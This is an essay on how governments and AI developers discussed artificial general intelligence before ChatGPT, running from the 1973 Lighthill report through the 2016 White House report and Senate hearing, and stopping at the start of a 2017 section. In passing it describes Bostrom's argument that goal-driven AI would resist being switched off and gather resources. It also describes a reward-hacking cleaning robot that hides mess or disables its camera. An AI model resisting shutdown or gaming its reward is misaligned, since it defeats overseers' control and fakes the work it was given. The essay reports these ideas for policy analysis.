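# How governments and AI developers discussed artificial general intelligence before ChatGPT

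## What general AI meant to governments before 2014

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that building one has been the declared aim of artificial intelligence research from its earliest days (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). Governments paid for much of that research, and officials occasionally asked how close the goal was. Such conversations were rare until OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after which they became routine. Officials who took part in the earlier conversations had some reason to be wary, because governments had already heard several rounds of promises about thinking machines and had funded a few of them.

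### The terms

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a few, such as translation or face recognition. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, is narrow because it cannot do anything else, even play chess. A general AI could fill in a tax return, learn organic chemistry from a textbook and then plan a factory, as one educated person might, without engineers rebuilding it between jobs. It would not have to be conscious. Russell leaves sentience out of his definition because AI researchers have little to say about it and because he thinks the concern should be competence.

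Superintelligence means a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a machine would have a lead over people in physics, law and military planning like the one AlphaGo has over human Go players. In AI, a timeline is an estimate of when general AI will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a US congressional committee a timeline of "26 years" in 2003, or 2029, although he had been asked about machines that surpass people.

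Older documents use other terms for general AI, and their definitions vary. A 1973 British report refers to "general-purpose" programs. Kurzweil used "strong" AI to mean AI at human level and beyond, so his term covers both general AI and superintelligence. OpenAI would later offer Congress an economic test, whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Because definitions differ, two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is general AI, which accounts for some of the disagreement over timelines.

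Most of the systems behind the later discussions are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical circuit, loosely inspired by brain cells, with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. To train one to recognise faces, engineers feed it labelled photographs, measure its errors, change the parameters slightly to reduce the errors, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of calculations this requires. Engineers used to assemble AI systems from parts they understood, and could usually predict whether a change would help. They can inspect every parameter of a trained network but, as Russell told the senators, still have very little idea how it works.

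A language model estimates how likely any sequence of words is. In Russell's example, "happy birthday" is far more common than "happy under". A model that only counts pairs of words produces text that hardly resembles English. A model that bases each word on the previous three produces text that is roughly grammatical but drifts off the subject. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it uses much more of the preceding text. The first version of ChatGPT, which had 175 billion parameters, could use about 3,000 words. Prediction at that scale was enough to produce essays, step-by-step arguments and working computer code, and nobody in the debates of 1973 or 2003 had seen a comparable system.

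For nearly the whole period before 2014, governments had no company like DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic to talk to, so officials heard about general AI from professors, inventors and their own advisers. These three developers matter most for what followed. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the maker of AlphaGo, in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Former OpenAI employees, among them Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021.

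### How developers and officials met

A public hearing leaves the fullest record. Legislators invite witnesses, who submit written statements and then answer questions aloud, and the government prints the transcript. The House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) includes Kurzweil's answer, along with the staff's briefing paper, the questions the committee sent to each witness beforehand, and the witnesses' financial disclosures. The weakness of a hearing is that everyone knows they are speaking on the record. Witnesses also have only about five minutes to speak, and members have about as long to question them.

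In a request for information, an agency publishes a list of questions and anyone may reply by a deadline. The agency usually publishes the replies, so readers can compare what a company wrote with what the agency later concluded. But nobody cross-examines the company, and publication doesn't prove that an official read the reply.

Panels that write reports for the US government include JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise chiefly on defence, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in 2021. The members' names and conclusions are normally public, but their deliberations are often private, and the body that commissioned the work may decide how much of it to publish.

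Private briefings leave no record by default. Historians learn of them from leaks, memoirs and court exhibits, such as those about OpenAI's founding, and in each case somebody with an interest in the story chose what to release. For example, at the 2003 hearing, Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, had too many questions about superhuman intelligence for his five minutes, so he invited the witnesses to lunch. The transcript includes the invitation but not any conversation that followed.

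### The Lighthill report

The best-known government verdict on general AI was an unfavourable one from Britain. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded academic science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Researchers at Edinburgh were also pressing for an expensive American computer, the DEC-10, which most of their US colleagues used. The Council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting about fifty people. Early in 1973 the Council published his survey with comments from other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*).

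The independence of Lighthill's view is open to question. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), drawing on the historian Agar's *What is science for* (2020), says that Lighthill received quite a strong steer about what the report should find. Lighthill also noted that the published version omitted all his specific comments on British research, which must have been the part most immediately useful to a British funding council.

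Lighthill divided the field into three categories. A was advanced automation, meaning machines that do a specific job, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system. B stood for both the "bridge" between them and building robots. He used "robot" to mean any device that mimics human abilities without replacing people at useful work, so a program that chatted about toy blocks counted. Work in A and C had disappointed people but produced some respectable results. He could find neither good results in B nor a good reason to continue it, and since B held the field together, he doubted that there was a single field.

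Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves in each position, looking two moves ahead, one for each side, means considering 900 possible sequences. Four moves ahead means 810,000, and six means 729 million. Faster computers help very little against growth like that. Programs got round it only when people supplied rules of thumb for which possibilities to ignore. The chess programs of 1972 played like a good county club player, but Lighthill gave the credit to the humans who had written the formula for judging a position, while the machine contributed speed. If every new subject needed its own stock of hand-entered human knowledge, then success at chess or chemistry was not progress toward a machine that could handle any subject.

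In *Part I Artificial Intelligence* (1972), Lighthill wrote that the general-purpose program, the field's "coveted long-term goal", "seems as remote as ever". He reported that people who had studied such work thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems that learn over a large body of knowledge to be developed in the twentieth century. But able and respected scientists had written to tell him that an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

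Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, and up to then he was right and his correspondents were wrong. His reasoning has held up less well. He assumed that people would have to write down useful knowledge for the machine, and he treated learning programs as a minor matter. The networks that Russell described fifty years later extract the knowledge from data instead. Even in 1972 there was a hint that he might be wrong, when Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the toy-blocks program. It took typed English commands, requested clarification of ambiguous ones and answered questions about what it had done. Lighthill admired it enough to add a postscript, in which he argued, apparently correctly, that the combinatorial explosion would stop the method from spreading to wider subjects.

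The BBC staged a debate on the report at the Royal Institution in London in June 1973. AIAI, University of Edinburgh's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017) preserves the material and lists Lighthill's opponents as Donald Michie of Edinburgh, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy of Stanford. The phrase most often attached to Lighthill's position appears in the programme's billing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. McCarthy's notes for the evening, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), criticise how Lighthill classified the subject. McCarthy defined artificial intelligence as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and apart from how humans or animals happen to realise them. He argued that Lighthill had no category for such study and so could not see the point of the experiments.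 This is a good objection to the way Lighthill divided the subject, but it does not show that general-purpose programs were any nearer.

The report contained no costed recommendations, but Lighthill predicted that work under B would lose prestige and then funding. Because the report was written for the funder, this prediction had a fair chance of coming true. According to the overview that now introduces Lighthill and colleagues, the report led to a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the Council that lasted almost a decade. Agar makes a more cautious claim in the abstract of *What is science for*, where he writes only that people have considered the report a major cause of the slowdown.

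### Japan and the Pentagon in the 1980s

Confidence in AI returned with expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from specialists, for instance to diagnose an infection or check an order for computer parts. This approach matched Lighthill's advice about using detailed human knowledge. Russell credits expert systems and programming languages based on formal logic with some of the first commercial uses of AI and an "immense explosion of interest in the US and Japan".

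Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The ten-year project aimed to build a new kind of computer that would draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, using many processors at once. The planners hoped these machines would translate, understand speech and pictures, and converse with ordinary users. The project alarmed other governments. In Britain, a review meeting in September 1982 led to the country's first major AI effort since the Lighthill report, as part of the Alvey Programme, a national computing scheme.

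The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced in 1983. DARPA planned to spend $600 million in the first five years and spent about $1 billion over a decade. It tied the research to three military products: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy. DARPA expected that developing these products would advance chips, parallel computers, machine vision and expert systems together.

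Neither programme produced the machine intelligence described in its prospectus. Japan spent more than ¥50 billion, roughly $400 million, and its engineers built working parallel computers that ran logic programs. But by the time the project ended in 1992, ordinary commercial machines were so fast and cheap that few people wanted the parallel ones. DARPA's vehicle drove itself slowly along a test road in Colorado, and the agency shifted its funding towards high-performance computing in general. Some of the hardware research proved useful. The expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases outside their rules, much as one would have expected from Lighthill's argument.

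An official who remembered all this had a sensible rule of thumb, which was to fund specific applications and discount talk of general intelligence. Researchers adapted in the 1990s, when many of them avoided the words "artificial intelligence" in describing their work. The rule had served well for twenty years. But it was based on the failure of particular methods, mostly hand-written knowledge and logic, and those failures were weak evidence about methods that nobody had yet tried at scale.

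### A question at a nanotechnology hearing

General AI next came up before the House Science Committee on 9 April 2003, at a hearing on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. The staff's briefing paper mentioned intelligent machines only in passing, when it cited a magazine article by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might endanger the human species, and a Michael Crichton novel about swarms of tiny robots. The committee's questions to Ray Kurzweil did not mention AI, since he was there as a forecaster of technology and as an inventor, known for a machine that reads print aloud to blind people.

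In his written testimony, Kurzweil argued that machines would surpass people because information technologies improve exponentially, with capability for a given price doubling about every year. Each technique, such as the flat silicon chip, eventually levels off, he wrote, but a new one replaces it. He plotted 49 calculating machines across the twentieth century to show that this had happened four times before the chip. He estimated that a human brain has about a hundred trillion connections, each performing about 200 calculations a second, which makes 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second per person. For the six billion people then alive, he put the total for all human thought at about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second. Human capacity would stay fixed while machine capacity kept doubling. He told the committee that computers would have more capacity than a human brain during the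 2020s, and that non-biological intelligence would vastly exceed biological intelligence well before 2050.

Kurzweil knew that computing capacity alone would not produce intelligence. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, with the help of tiny robots that would scan it from inside the bloodstream. This was by far the most speculative part of his forecast, because even a regular trend in the price of computing can't be used to predict when anyone will understand the brain. He replied to doubtful specialists that biochemists in 1985 had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the human genome and thought finishing in fifteen years was absurd, yet the project finished slightly early. The example is a fair warning against assuming that progress will continue at today's pace, but the genome project had a known method and an obvious finishing point, which reverse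 engineering intelligence lacked. Large language models were later built by training on text, without anyone having to decode the brain first.

Sherman was the member who took up the subject. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" and pointed out that the world had needed a system to control nuclear weapons less than a decade after Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about nuclear explosions. He thought the next intelligence might be humanity's offspring, its competitor, or a bit of both. With his time up, he asked each witness how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond that of any known human. He advised them to pick a number large enough that no one could hold them to it, "because we will forget your answer in less than a decade".

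Kurzweil said 26 years. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, said 45, which would be 2048. Christine Peterson, who ran the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology education group, said 25 to 30, and added that she was surprised to hear the question in Congress. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, said he hoped never, and asked why public money should help produce "an eventual race of post-humans". Kurzweil objected that the technology would enhance the human species rather than replace it.

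The exchange is weak evidence for forecasting. The three people who gave numbers had no time to explain them, and only one of them worked in AI. Colvin said later in the session that such possibilities were too far off to study with any great accuracy, and she wanted the research money spent on the health effects of particles already in use. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, made a joke and called on the next member.

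In 2003, however, Congress included the subject in a law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* lists as Public Law 108-153. Under the act, the national nanotechnology programme's activities include ensuring that researchers take account of ethical, legal and environmental concerns, one of which is the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The phrase was still in the U.S. Code in 2018.

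## 2014 to 2016: warnings about superintelligence reach the White House and the Senate

In July 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen once machines could do intellectual work better than people. He thought such machines might well destroy the human species, whereas Kurzweil had told Congress in 2003 that they would enhance it. A politician could follow Bostrom's reasons without knowing any computer science.

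Bostrom argued that the step from human-level AI to something far beyond it might be short, because a machine that is good at designing AI could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same faster. He also argued that an intelligent system need not have good goals, since it could plan brilliantly and still have making paperclips as its only goal. Nearly any goal would give a system a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because it might otherwise fail to achieve that goal. And people are bad at saying completely what they want, so a harmless-looking instruction could leave out something vital. If Bostrom was right, engineers had to solve the problem of control before anyone ran the first such machine, because they might not get a second attempt. Many AI researchers doubted that machines would improve themselves so quickly, or at all. Bostrom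 did not commit to a date, which made his claims harder to refute than Kurzweil's but gave officials less to act on.

Elon Musk, who runs the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter that August. In October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he said that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence. His comparison of AI to summoning a demon made headlines, including Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014). Slashdot's *Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence "Demon"* also quoted him as "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international.

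In *Complaint*, the opening document of a lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk (2024) alleges that he met President Barack Obama in 2015, explained the dangers of AI and argued for regulation. He says he felt that Obama understood, but "regulation never came". This is one side's account, written nine years later for a court case, and it does not include Obama's response. Obama mentioned Musk's concern in a 2016 interview, so the two men evidently did discuss it. Musk repeated the message to state governors in 2017.

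Bostrom made the argument to diplomats in person in October 2015, when he and Max Tegmark spoke at United Nations headquarters in New York. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute to work on such risks. Georgia's mission to the UN and a UN research institute on crime and justice organised the event, a briefing that required no decisions from delegates. It also covered national plans against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

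### The regulation letter

Sam Altman, who ran the startup investment firm Y Combinator, wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss it as very far off. In March he argued for regulation, suggesting among other things that companies should periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Later that month, according to Musk, Altman asked him to help draft an open letter to the US government about AI, and the two began to approach possible signatories.

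In April Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote to Musk that he had heard from several people about a letter asking the president to regulate AI. Musk defended the idea, writing that good regulation might speed up AI in the long term because without it some disaster could lead to a ban on research. Five days later Hassabis announced the first meeting of an ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. Musk agreed to join and offered SpaceX's factory for the meeting, but he later decided that the board was a façade for slowing down regulation. The timing is consistent with his suspicion but doesn't prove it. By the end of the year he was backing a competing laboratory.

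Musk seems to have confused two letters when he says that the letter was published on 28 October 2015 with more than 11,000 signatures, including Stephen Hawking's. The letter Hawking signed was very probably the Future of Life Institute's open letter on research priorities. That letter was already public in January 2015, before Altman approached Musk, and it called for research, not regulation.

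Emails released in the litigation between Musk and OpenAI suggest what became of the other letter. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He therefore thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI under some sort of non-profit, and said the project would obviously comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk thought this was probably worth a conversation.

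On 24 June, Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory's mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. Five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman wanted to hold the regulation letter until the laboratory was running. He could then release it with a message that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk's name off the letter and suspected more people would support it once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

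OpenAI announced its formation on 11 December 2015, and there is no sign that Altman ever released the letter calling for regulation. Waiting was defensible, since Washington might pay more attention to a working laboratory than to a blogger. But by the time the White House asked for advice in 2016, two of the people who had drafted the letter were chairing an organisation that the regulation would cover.

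In private, OpenAI's leaders were also discussing subjects they hardly raised with officials. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". In February Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind", by which he presumably meant general AI, might not pass 50% in two or three years but would likely pass 10%. This estimate was far from anything the White House would publish that year, but it is a poor guide to his considered opinion, because he was urging his colleagues to hire faster and said in the same email that it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate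 them.

### The White House asks for advice

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, began its work on AI in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. OSTP planned public workshops, a request for written comments and a report. A new subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, through which federal agencies coordinate their research policy, would write the report. Ed Felten, a computer scientist then serving as deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. In Britain, a House of Commons committee was also running an inquiry into AI that year.

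The five workshops ran from 24 May to 7 July, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. Most of the programme covered topics such as law, public services and employment. The workshop closest to Bostrom's subject, on technology, safety and control, took place in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, spoke there about "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper he had just published with colleagues at Google and elsewhere.

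The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. If its makers reward it whenever it sees no mess, it may learn to switch off its camera, or to cover the mess with something it can't see through. Researchers call this reward hacking. The robot might also knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. Officials quoted these examples at length in their report, probably because the paper turned Bostrom's worry about incomplete instructions into an engineering problem in machines that someone might soon sell. People could want that problem solved without believing in superintelligence.

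At the same workshop, Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that because nobody could see why the algorithms did what they did, developers should list the bad outcomes that might occur and build specialised tests to rule out each one. This advice is sensible for a photo-labelling program but weaker for a system that finds strategies its developers never thought of, because those strategies will not be on the list.

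OSTP published its request for information in June, closed it on 22 July and released the 161 responses on 6 September. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, selected fourteen that dealt with safety or the long term. The extracts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* show the range of opinion, though not how common each opinion was among the 161 responses.

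The more worried respondents mostly asked for research money. Bostrom's institute offered four topics it considered ready to fund: supervising a system when feedback is rare, keeping a system from resisting interruption, preventing reward hacking, and inferring what people want from how they behave. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted researchers to be trained differently as well. He wrote that machine-learning researchers were used to building something and seeing what happened, and that nobody should approach the final development of superintelligent machines that way. He recommended the habits of computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, recalled that the statistician I. J. Good had estimated the economic value of an "ultraintelligent" machine at a million times that of John Maynard Keynes, but had said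 it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

Replies from companies varied. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that over the very long term AI systems would have to understand their users' values and be aligned with them, and that public funding could help researchers start early. Google and its research company X both recommended the work on concrete safety problems. Manuel Beltran of Boeing, the aircraft maker, used the strongest language about general AI. He told the White House that it had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", and called for long-term work on the ethics of pursuing it.

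Others thought the whole subject was a distraction. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce attributed the fear of rogue AI to a belief that machines could become sentient, which he considered a misunderstanding of AI. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs". The two main scientific societies made similar criticisms in milder terms. Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, and that successes like AlphaGo had misled people into thinking AI had general, human-level ability. Sven Koenig, for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, said that superhuman AI was decades away and might never come.

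Day's argument addresses the wrong concern. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, explained in his own response that the concern was that a machine might pursue the goals its programmers gave it too well, when those were not quite the goals they had intended, rather than that machines would wake up and rebel. The scientific societies had a better case, because they were describing the machines of 2016, which were narrow. But a claim about what most researchers believe does not address Bostrom's argument, and few of those researchers had studied the question.

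Almost none of the commenters wanted new laws. Soares recommended against broad regulation because AI research could do so much good and experts were so uncertain about its future. He preferred that governments encourage laboratories to cooperate rather than race each other. Smith, who came closest to proposing a restriction, wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. Officials reported a general consensus among the commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time.

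### The October report

The result was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 12 October 2016. It defines general AI as a notional future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is "at least as advanced as a person" across the full range of cognitive tasks. Like Russell's definition, this one concerns competence and does not require consciousness. It is also demanding, because a machine that beat people at nearly every cognitive task but failed at a few would not qualify.

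John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, wrote in their covering letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years, that is, before late 2036. In the body of the report, officials agreed with what they took to be the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades".

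Their reasons resembled Lighthill's. Researchers had spent decades trying to broaden narrow systems and had made little progress, because each problem seemed to need its own methods. Officials also recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. They conceded that expert estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and that the success of very large neural networks had surprised some experts. They did not ask what would happen if the networks kept growing.

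Some of the evidence White House officials cited fits poorly with their conclusion that general AI was "very unlikely" before late 2036. In a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, half of the respondents thought it was at least 50% likely by 2040. Anyone who accepts both estimates must put nearly all of that 50% into about four years. The officials called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and they had some reason to discount it, because its respondents included people attending a conference on general AI. But they also cited a review which found that technology forecasts of more than ten years were rarely better than a coin flip. That should have lowered their confidence in their own 20-year forecast as much as in anyone else's.

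Officials described the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better successors, and said people could lose control or die out as a result. They noted that some influential industry leaders had recently publicised such fears. They concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, they said, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and pay for research into longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This would build skills the government might need later.

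This was a fair argument in 2016. Nobody had a system that regulators could usefully have stopped, and work on reward hacking would help with both a cleaning robot and a superintelligence. But the argument fails when the two sets of policies differ. A government that took the danger seriously might want to limit the largest training runs, inspect laboratories or negotiate with other countries, and concerns about privacy and biased software give no reason to do any of this. Some of these measures take years to arrange, so the officials were relying on getting enough warning to change course. That made the part of the report on how to monitor progress important.

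At the workshops and in other meetings, officials had asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden gradually until one could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks. One milestone they suggested was a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others expected a single method to take over work that had required several. A third group was waiting for solutions to particular technical problems, especially transfer learning, where a system applies what it has learned in one task to another. With transfer learning, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

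These were good questions, and the answers were better than the forecast. Large language models later took over translation, summarising, question answering and programming with a single method, and they could write poetry in Russian, all before any robot could keep house like a person. Officials waiting for such a robot would have missed the change, but they would have had some warning by about 2020 if they had watched for unified methods or transfer learning.

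The National Science and Technology Council made three recommendations on monitoring. Its AI subcommittee should follow developments, report regularly to senior members of the administration, especially about milestones, and update its list of milestones as expert opinion changed. The government should watch for the same milestones in other countries. Industry should keep the government informed of its general progress, including whether it expected to reach a milestone soon. Altman had proposed something similar to this last recommendation in March 2015, but he was writing about regulators, while the Council relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Officials recognized that most basic research was still being published, and that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. They had little time to set up any monitoring before Obama left office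 in January 2017.

### Obama, MIRI and Hibbard

Obama discussed general AI in an interview with the magazine *Wired* that same October. As quoted by MIRI, he said that it was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security. He thought it sensible, as a precaution, to work out which "benchmarks" would show that general AI was coming. If people could see it approaching over three decades, five, or whatever the latest estimates were, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to figure it out. He also acknowledged that it might never come, since some people argued that the problem was more complicated than others made out.

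It was unusual for a sitting president to discuss the subject in this much detail, and Obama's position was the same as his advisers', with the same weakness. Bostrom and Critch argued that the theory of control had to come first, whereas Obama expected a later generation to start on it after the benchmarks appeared. His plan works if decades pass between the warning and the machine.

MIRI called the White House report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. Officials had acknowledged the debate about AI risk, recommended research on longer-term capabilities, and cited one of MIRI's own papers, on the errors in famous AI predictions. They proposed no broad regulation, which MIRI had also advised against. Two years after *Superintelligence*, it was a gain for MIRI that the government was discussing the problem without ridicule, and MIRI hoped a longer conversation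 would follow.

Bill Hibbard was less pleased, and in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) he objected to a sentence comparing the promise of AI with the effect of mobile computing. He thought AI was better compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. Since brains are physical, he argued, technology will eventually produce better ones, and machines will then do every job better and more cheaply than people. He was especially worried about inequality between minds, because human brains are all roughly equal in intelligence but artificial ones could differ as much as buildings do in size. If wealth could buy a bigger brain, which then brought more wealth, a few minds would become far more intelligent than the rest, and ordinary people would no longer understand the discussions in which those minds settled policy.

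Hibbard suspected that officials knew better and had played the matter down to avoid alarming the public. He gave no evidence for this and did not mention the paragraphs where they discussed human extinction. His complaint about the remedies is stronger. The White House wanted openness about how certain publicly funded systems made decisions, while Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, including private ones. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful systems as it does nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, partly because he accepted that openness might help people with bad intentions. He said companies were working hard to make machines converse as well as people do, which happened within six years, and predicted that people would adopt these machines as constant companions whose influence would be hard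 to resist.

### The Senate hearing of 30 November 2016

Three days after Hibbard's essay, and six years to the day before the release of ChatGPT, the Senate subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, describes the hearing as the first that Congress had devoted solely to AI.

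The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) lists five witnesses. Andrew Moore had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop. Andrew Futreal worked on cancer genomics in Texas, and Steve Chien worked on autonomous spacecraft for NASA. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) introduced himself as director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond and co-chair of the Partnership on AI, a new organisation that large technology companies had set up. The fifth witness, Greg Brockman, was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, which had started with the aim of building general AI.

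Cruz's main theme was competition. In his opening statement, he said that AI could benefit the economy but that China and other countries were beginning to invest in it. Route Fifty (2016) quotes him as saying it was vital for the United States to "remain a global leader". He also asked about fears of AI. According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), he brought up Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and Musk's remark about the demon. This was awkward for Brockman because Musk was co-chair of OpenAI.

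The Register (2016) reported that Brockman gave a timeline of ten to a hundred years for general AI, and that Horvitz talked about the hype surrounding the field. Brockman's range was too wide to commit him to much, but it began in 2026, and the White House's October report had just said that general AI was not at all likely before late 2036. A senator who had read that report could have learned more by asking Brockman how likely he thought general AI was to arrive between 2026 and 2036.

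Brockman's written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, also described general AI as closer than the White House had: "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones." White House officials had seen a "broad chasm" between the two. The views differed partly because Brockman defined general AI less strictly. He meant systems with a suite of abilities that could solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble, but he did not require them to match a person at everything. The large language models of 2022 arguably met his definition, though they did not meet the White House's.

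Researchers usually measured an AI system on a fixed set of test questions, such as photographs to label. Brockman concluded that this would not be enough for systems that could attempt many tasks and act in the world, so he wanted the government to sponsor harder public contests. The precedent was ImageNet, an image-recognition competition that began in 2010 and was deliberately too difficult for the systems of the time, until a neural network won it in 2012 and set off the current AI boom. He also wanted the government to monitor the whole field and forecast its progress, because advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades" and the public needed a way to tell progress from hype. He supported the White House's proposal for meetings with industry, where companies could learn what to track in their own work to give the government "telemetry".

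This was useful advice, and much of it anticipated what governments later tried to do. But Brockman's statement does not mention superintelligence or loss of control, or ask for regulation. He compared AI to the internet, whose designers had added security as an afterthought, and advised people to think about safety, security and ethics early. The year before, his co-founder Altman had called superhuman machines probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and planned a letter about constraints on them. The subcommittee had invited Brockman to talk about the economy and American competitiveness, so he may have been keeping to the subject.

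Brockman was also more enthusiastic about openness than his colleagues were in private. He wrote that industry laboratories were publishing everything they discovered and keeping back only the details of their products, and that this had concentrated the world's AI research around the United States. That was roughly true in 2016. He did not add that OpenAI expected to share less as its systems improved, although Sutskever had told him so in January. This was hardly a secret, since Brockman had drafted a similar caution for a *Wired* article in March. But it mattered for the monitoring he was recommending, because if laboratories stopped publishing, the government would depend on what they chose to report.

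The senators were more interested in economic questions. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, cited Musk too, but for his prediction that robots might take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living. Inverse reported that Nelson asked, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" Brockman asked for more federal money for basic research and said the country could not do too much of it. CRA noted that members seemed particularly keen to remove barriers to innovation, and that they saw reason to study policy now because technology moves so much faster than policy.

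## 2017: defence advisers, intelligence officials and claims of a race with China

In the summer of 2016, while White House officials were running their workshops, the Pentagon asked JASON, a group of independent scientists, about general AI. Stephen Welby, the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering, sponsored the study. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* came out in January 2017. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit group in Washington, was the first to report on it.

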